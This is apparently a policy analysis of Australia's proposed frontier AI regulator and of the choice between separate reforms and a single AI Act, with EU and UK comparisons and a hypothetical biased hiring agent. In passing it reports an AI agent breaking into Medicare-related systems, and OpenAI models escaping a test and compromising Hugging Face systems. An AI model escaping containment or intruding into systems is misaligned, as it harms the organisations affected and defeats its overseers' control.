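### What exists of the regulator

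The regulator would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to assess risks, publish a safety framework, maintain security controls, let independent evaluators test their models and rapidly notify the government of incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the security controls would apply at every stage of development as well as deployment. This may be the most important detail in the announcement for incidents like the Medicare one, because the agent was not a product and a law that applied only from when a model went on sale would not have covered it.

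The government has not said how large the promised "significant penalties" would be. It appears to have announced no budget for the regulator, and has not explained whether the regulator will be a new agency or part of an existing one. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government defines frontier companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, but this is not yet a legal test. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to check, but could miss a capable model trained with little computing power. Basing the threshold on what models can do would target capable models more directly, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law covers it.

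The duties would form part of the Australian Standards for AI, which Albanese was already planning to bring to Parliament as a bill early in 2027. Information Age also expects the safety legislation in 2027, but the government has set no date for it and plans more consultation before drafting. Ministers already had an Office of AI to do the work and a planned bill that could include the duties, which probably helps explain why they could announce a regulator only seven weeks after the incident became public.

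### Can Australia bind foreign developers?

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and Australia accounts for less than 2% of the world economy. A company could decide that an Australian evaluation is not worth the trouble and release its best model there late or not at all. American companies could also ask their government to object, as the US ambassador did over the duty of care.

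Australia has some leverage because AI companies want its land and renewable energy. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The review recommends encouraging AI companies to put research and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage". But a government that has courted a company's investment may be reluctant to fine it.

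Courts have applied Australian law to foreign technology companies before. In 2016 the Federal Court ordered Valve, a US games company that sold to Australians online, to pay A$3 million for misleading them about refunds. But in 2024 the same court declined to extend an order that would have made the social media company X hide a video of a Sydney stabbing from users worldwide. A duty to tell the Australian government when an AI agent breaks into an Australian system is closer to the Valve case. Australia would need the company's cooperation or an agreement with the United States to inspect every stage of a training run in California, a demand more like the order against X.

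Companies with no business in Australia are harder to regulate. An agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere, and the June incident did not depend on OpenAI having Australian customers. The proposed duties apply to companies that *operate* in the country. They would bind OpenAI, which has apologised and set up a task force, but might not bind a laboratory that sells nothing there and would not respond to a letter. Criminal law covers more of these cases in principle, because federal computer offences can apply to acts overseas that affect computers in Australia, but a conviction would have little effect if no one could collect the fine.

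That is an argument for international rules, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want. It is a weaker argument against acting alone, because the companies most likely to be running the most capable agents also have something to lose in Australia. A modest duty to report could also spread to other countries, because once a company has a procedure for telling one government within three days, telling another takes little extra work.

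### Overlap, cost and the early reactions

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems and copied records, its developer might have to deal with the new regulator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the privacy regulator and the police. The review found that information already moves too slowly between such bodies. Adding another could slow it further, or speed it up if developers had to report only to the regulator and the regulator had to alert everyone else. Under that arrangement, OpenAI would not have needed to find the right inbox at Services Australia, and staff there would not have had to work out for themselves whether the incident was new.

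The rules themselves overlap less. The eSafety Commissioner would look at what a chatbot tells a child, the consumer regulator at how a company sells it, and the AI regulator at whether the underlying model is under control. A dispute is most likely over consumer chatbots that run on frontier models, where the risk assessments required by the duty of care and the new standards would partly overlap. Parliament could let one document meet both requirements.

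The cost to the budget need not be large, since the rules would cover perhaps a dozen companies. The government could recover it through a levy, as it does for banks and financial firms. Evaluation is the most expensive part, but Australia could accept tests by the British or American institutes and spend its own money on questions they leave out. This would also spare companies from repeating the same work in every country.

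OpenAI has offered to help develop "practical approaches" to identifying and disclosing such incidents, but its offer does not endorse criminal liability. The technology workers' society did not oppose the plan and worried mainly about who would carry it out. Michael Duffy of Monash University said the potential harm "could be quite significant". Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety had asked for an institute and binding rules on developers. The proposal would give the group a good part of what it wanted if it becomes law.

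The Coalition's main complaint about the duty of care, that vaguely defined harms lead platforms to delete lawful speech, hardly applies to a rule about agents that break into computers. Its preference for using existing laws does apply, but is hard to defend here because those laws did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. The opposition could make a better case against the regulator by arguing that a reporting duty and a stronger criminal offence don't need a new agency, since the Australian Signals Directorate could receive the reports and the police could investigate. The government could reply that neither is equipped to judge whether a company's safety framework is any good. The AI Safety Institute, with about A$7.5 million a year, is only barely equipped to do so at present.

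## Do separate reforms protect people better than one AI law would?

Neither approach clearly protects people better. Even in the European Union, which has an AI Act, people harmed by AI have to rely mostly on older privacy and discrimination laws to get compensation. A general AI law is better suited to making companies test a product before they sell it. Australia's five priorities would probably not require such testing for ordinary AI products, such as software that screens job applicants.

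### The case for several laws

AI causes many kinds of harm, and it is hard to write one rule for all of them. A welfare agency that raises a false debt has to cancel it, while a warehouse that sets unsafe work targets has to lower them. The people who know most about each problem usually work for an existing regulator. The medicines regulator can judge how many tumours a scanning program may acceptably miss, but a new AI agency would have to hire someone who could.

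Britain's privacy regulator used this expertise to audit companies that sell AI hiring tools, relying on general data protection law. It found in 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants by protected characteristics, while others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. But the audits were voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have declined.

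Laws that don't mention a specific technology also tend to last longer. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on such models before the Act passed. Australia's ban on misleading conduct dates from 1974 and needed no amendment to cover Trivago's algorithm.

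In its April reply to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government compared AI with electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that can reshape business and public services. The comparison gives only weak support for regulating what people do with AI instead of the technology itself, because Australian states have electrical safety laws and the Online Safety Act is a law about the internet. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a policy centre at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that technology-neutral law is only Australia's default and that some laws single out a technology.

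The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* recommends using existing laws and regulators first, and technology-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission warns that poorly designed rules could stifle AI, which it expects to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, with considerable uncertainty. That is roughly 0.4% a year, so a law that delayed every use of AI by a year would leave output per hour about 0.4% lower than otherwise. However, the 4.3% is an estimate of what AI might add in total, rather than how much of that an AI Act would prevent, and a law limited to hiring, credit and similar decisions would not affect most uses.

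A broad definition could still burden harmless uses. A bakery that uses software to predict bread sales might have to pay a lawyer to find out whether an AI Act covered it. The EU limits this problem by attaching most duties to a list of uses and exempting tools that do only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts CVs into a common format is generally exempt, but one that ranks applicants is not.

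Some people who prefer technology-neutral law also want reform soon. The Human Technology Institute advised looking for gaps in the areas of greatest risk and urgently carrying out reforms "left sitting on the shelf" (UTS, 2025). Relying on existing laws works only if Parliament keeps them up to date, and privacy reform has taken years.

### Fraser's argument about coherence

Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, published the most direct criticism of the July list two days after the ministers released it. *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* (Fraser, 2026) begins with the guardrails the government dropped. Two and a half years of consultation and expert advice had found existing laws inadequate, but the government then relied on those laws in its National AI Plan without acknowledging the contradiction. It also spent 15 months and A$200,000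 convening an expert body on AI, then scrapped it in February 2026.

Fraser then goes through the July priorities and finds that they are mostly delayed work. The commitment to consult on more privacy reform dates from 2024, and the Robodebt royal commission recommended action on automated decisions in July 2023. Consumer protection is an odd inclusion because Treasury had concluded nine months earlier that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI.

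Fraser concludes that "AI safety" is a label for a collection of projects, with no explanation of how they fit together or who will coordinate them. The Office of AI might coordinate them, but Fraser found its role, resources and powers unclear. Fraser wants the AI Safety Institute to have more money, greater independence and powers to hold AI companies accountable. The article's one hopeful point is that the duty of care is general enough to be the basis of a coherent policy, if the government delivers it.

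The complaint about delay is now somewhat weaker. Within about four months, Parliament had passed the duty of care, Rowland had published a draft privacy bill and Albanese had proposed a regulator with some of the powers that Fraser wanted for the institute. The complaint about coherence is stronger. The duty of care seems too narrow to tie the reforms together, because it would not obviously cover an unfair decision about a job or a loan. Albanese proposed the regulator in response to a break-in, not as part of a plan to coordinate the five reforms.

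Fraser does not ask for a single AI Act, and passing one would not guarantee coherence. The EU has one, but several authorities may enforce it within the same member country. Australia could instead have one agency find the gaps between its laws and report them by a set deadline.

### Chaney's 18 recommendations

Kate Chaney criticised the government from a similar position in June. *Seizing the Reins on AI* (Chaney, 2026) introduces a discussion paper with 18 recommendations, written after consultation with 30 experts. The recommendations fall under five goals: setting up structures to govern AI, capturing opportunities, dealing with current harms, preparing for emerging risks and sharing the benefits. Some go well beyond safety, such as a tax on international technology companies and a program of "National AI Missions" in fields including health research and disaster prediction.

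The government has since adopted or promised several of the ideas.

| What Chaney asked for in June 2026 | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A digital duty of care | Passed on 25 November |
| An age limit of 16 for companion apps that simulate emotional intimacy | Not adopted, but the duty of care has a narrower clause on dependence |
| Transparency from frontier AI developers | Proposed on 10 November, with no draft law |
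| Binding rules for data centres | Promised for a bill in early 2027 |
| Proper funding for the AI Safety Institute | No increase apparent |

The main disagreement is about when to act. In the introduction to *AI Discussion Paper*, Chaney accepts that nobody knows how powerful AI will become but treats this as a reason to prepare, since overseas companies will otherwise make the decisions. The Productivity Commission wants lawmakers to show that existing law falls short before they act. Its approach makes sense for harms that appear gradually and that a court can put right, but it is riskier for harms that spread before anyone notices them, as could happen when a hiring program rejects thousands of people in an afternoon.

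Kate Chaney does not necessarily want one AI Act either, according to an article on her website. It also quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks existing laws are not enough but that it matters less whether new protections come in one Act or several.

### Who wants an AI Act?

Some groups want a general AI law as well as stronger existing laws. In 2023, CHOICE's *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* proposed economy-wide measures and an AI Commissioner who would work with existing regulators and could seek criminal and civil penalties. It also proposed a digital ombudsman to settle individual complaints. Australians for AI Safety wanted to put its proposed binding rules for developers in an AI Act with mandatory guardrails.

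The finance workers' union backed dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*. The union was responding to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024), which proposed defining high-risk uses by general principles, supplemented by a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models. This would have been more flexible than a fixed list, but it might have put any company selling a general chatbot in the high-risk category, even if customers mostly used the chatbot to write emails.

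Business groups are more wary. The Business Council of Australia (2025) accepted that there are risks to address but argued against a "fear-first mindset". In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, the Coalition senators on the 2024 committee, wanted safeguards that would not infringe on AI's opportunities. But companies may not find separate reforms simple. *From patchwork to playbook*, by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Clayton Utz, describes "a crowded field of AI inquiries, standards and expectations".

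Other critics mainly want protection that people can enforce. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, in its *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026), calls the current framework voluntary, fragmented and "ex post", meaning that it acts after the harm. But some existing duties, notably in workplace safety, are binding and preventive. The Alannah and Madeline Foundation (2026), a children's charity, favours repairing existing laws through AI product safety standards, a duty of care and a digital ombudsman.

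The parliamentary committee appointed in August 2026 had delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, by 24 November. The report supported an AI safety regulator and a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A technology executive quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* said the report also called for a "risk-based framework", which could mean one Act or several.

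### A hiring agent that rejects people and leaks their data

We can compare the two approaches using a hypothetical case. An Australian homewares chain with a turnover of A$300 million receives 4,000 applications for 200 jobs. It uses an AI hiring agent from a Texas developer with no Australian office. The agent reads CVs, interviews applicants by chat and rejects 3,200 of the applications before any human sees them.

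The agent marks down anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. Of the 2,000 women who apply, 600 have such a gap, compared with 200 of the 2,000 men. One of the 600 women is Leila, who took two years off to care for a baby. The agent also misreads dates, and it rejects Tom for a gap he never had. A month later, a fault in the developer's storage exposes everyone's interviews and passport scans.

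| What went wrong | Law that applies | Who enforces it | What the applicant can obtain | Where nothing applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila loses marks for a career break | Sex discrimination law | The Australian Human Rights Commission conciliates, and a court can decide | An apology or compensation | No regulator has to approve the tool before use |
| The agent misreads Tom's CV | Privacy Act rules on accuracy, access and correction | The privacy regulator | Corrected data, and possibly compensation | No general right to a fair assessment |
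| A program makes the decision | Privacy Act disclosure rule, from 10 December 2026 | The privacy regulator | A general statement in the retailer's privacy policy | No right to individual reasons or human review |
| The files leak | Privacy Act rules on security and data breaches | The privacy regulator | Notice of a serious breach, and possibly compensation | No right under the Act to sue over a careless leak |
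| The developer sold a faulty tool | Consumer law if its advertising was misleading, and perhaps discrimination law | The consumer regulator and the courts | Probably little directly | No specific duty to test hiring software for errors or bias before sale |

Leila has the best claim. The rule about gaps disadvantages 30% of the women and 10% of the men, so the retailer would have to prove that it was reasonable. Since 2024, someone who brings a federal discrimination case and loses has not usually had to pay the other side's costs. But Leila would struggle to discover the pattern, because she sees only her own rejection email and the pattern appears only in the records of all 4,000 applicants. The government warned years ago that people assessed by an opaque system "may have limited ability to understand or question decisions", in a passage quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating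 the AI Industry in Australia*.

Tom is worse off because an employer can generally reject someone for a bad reason as long as it's lawful. He can ask for his file, but the retailer may withhold his score if releasing it would reveal a commercially sensitive decision process. He could complain that the retailer used inaccurate data, but any compensation would probably be for the lost chance of a job rather than a lost salary, because 4,000 people applied for 200 jobs and the average applicant had a one in 20 chance of being hired.

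The Privacy Act can cover the leak even though the developer is overseas, because it can make an Australian company answerable for what an overseas recipient does with the data the company sends. The regulator could pursue the retailer, and the developer too if it carries on business in Australia. But if the employer were a café with a turnover of A$2 million, the Privacy Act would probably not apply to it, and Tom might have no remedy.

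Discrimination law might also cover the developer. The federal Sex Discrimination Act applies to employment agencies, which it defines to include businesses that help employers find workers. In 2024 a US court allowed a somewhat similar claim to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software. No Australian court seems to have decided whether the developer of an AI tool counts as an employment agency.

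The five priorities would fill few of these gaps. The draft privacy bill would require the retailer's use of data to pass a fairness test, which might help Tom. The framework for automated decisions covers only federal agencies, and the workplace forum has no power to make rules. The proposed AI safety regulator would oversee frontier developers, so a company that builds hiring software on another company's model would probably fall outside its rules. The dropped guardrails would have done more, because they included testing, human oversight and a way to challenge decisions in high-risk settings.

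Leila would also have to complain to one body about her rejection and another about the leak. The digital ombudsman that CHOICE and the children's charity support could take both complaints if its remit covered hiring. Parliament could create this ombudsman without passing an AI Act.

### The same applicant in the EU

On paper, the EU's AI Act fills the two largest gaps in the table. It classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. The developer, even if based in Texas, would have to manage risks, check the training data for bias and complete an assessment before selling the tool in the EU. The employer would have to have a competent person oversee the system and tell applicants about it. Leila could ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

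But these rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, do not seem to apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. So in December 2026 the Act's high-risk rules give an applicant in Lyon no more protection than Leila has from them in Melbourne.

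Other parts of the Act are in force. Its bans on certain practices, including most uses of AI to read employees' emotions, have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026.

The applicant in Lyon is still better protected than Leila, but mainly because of the EU's general data protection law. Since 2018 it has restricted fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, who can usually insist that a human reconsider. They can also sue for compensation if a breach of the law harms them. The AI Act gives the Lyon applicant no compensation. Much of the protection that Australia lacks therefore comes from a technology-neutral law, which supports Australia's method but not its current Privacy Act.

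A dedicated AI law seems more useful for incidents that nobody outside a company can see. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, about the incident. But the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against concluding too quickly that the EU handles reporting far better than US states do.

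### Britain has tried Australia's method for longer

Britain also relies mainly on existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of Britain's AI policy published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the government adopted a "pro-innovation" strategy in 2022 and told regulators to take a light approach. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 but did not regulate how companies develop frontier models. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised to address this.

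Two parliamentary committees have since criticised the results. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates it. The committee also objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their products. The invented retailer is in a similar position, because it would be easier for Leila and the privacy regulator to pursue than the company in Texas.

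In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in British safeguards, including legal powers to access models, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Australia's proposed regulator would deal with the first two, but its published outline does not appear to mention whistleblowers.

Parliamentary committees exist partly to find fault with governments, and neither report measures whether AI harms people more in Britain than in the EU. It is too early to make that comparison, because the EU has postponed the part of its Act that matters most to people like Leila.

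### What Australians tell pollsters

In a survey of about 1,000 Australians in late 2024 and early 2025, 77% said AI needs regulation. Only 30% agreed that current laws and safeguards were adequate to make AI use safe and protect people from harm. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne ran the survey with the accounting firm KPMG, as part of a study in 47 countries.

In early 2024 Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jess Graham, researchers associated with the University of Queensland, asked 1,141 Australian adults for their views on AI risk. About 80% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 86% supported a new government body dedicated to AI regulation. Of these results, the support for a new body is the most relevant to the choice between separate reforms and one AI law, but survey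 respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a proposal, and the question did not offer the alternative of giving existing regulators more money.

Chaney, the MP for Curtin in Perth, surveyed the electorate, and eight in ten respondents thought the government was not doing enough about AI. Chaney's article doesn't give the exact question or the number of responses, and people who answer an MP's survey about AI probably care about it more than their neighbours do. None of the reported results shows whether Australians would prefer one AI Act to several amended laws.
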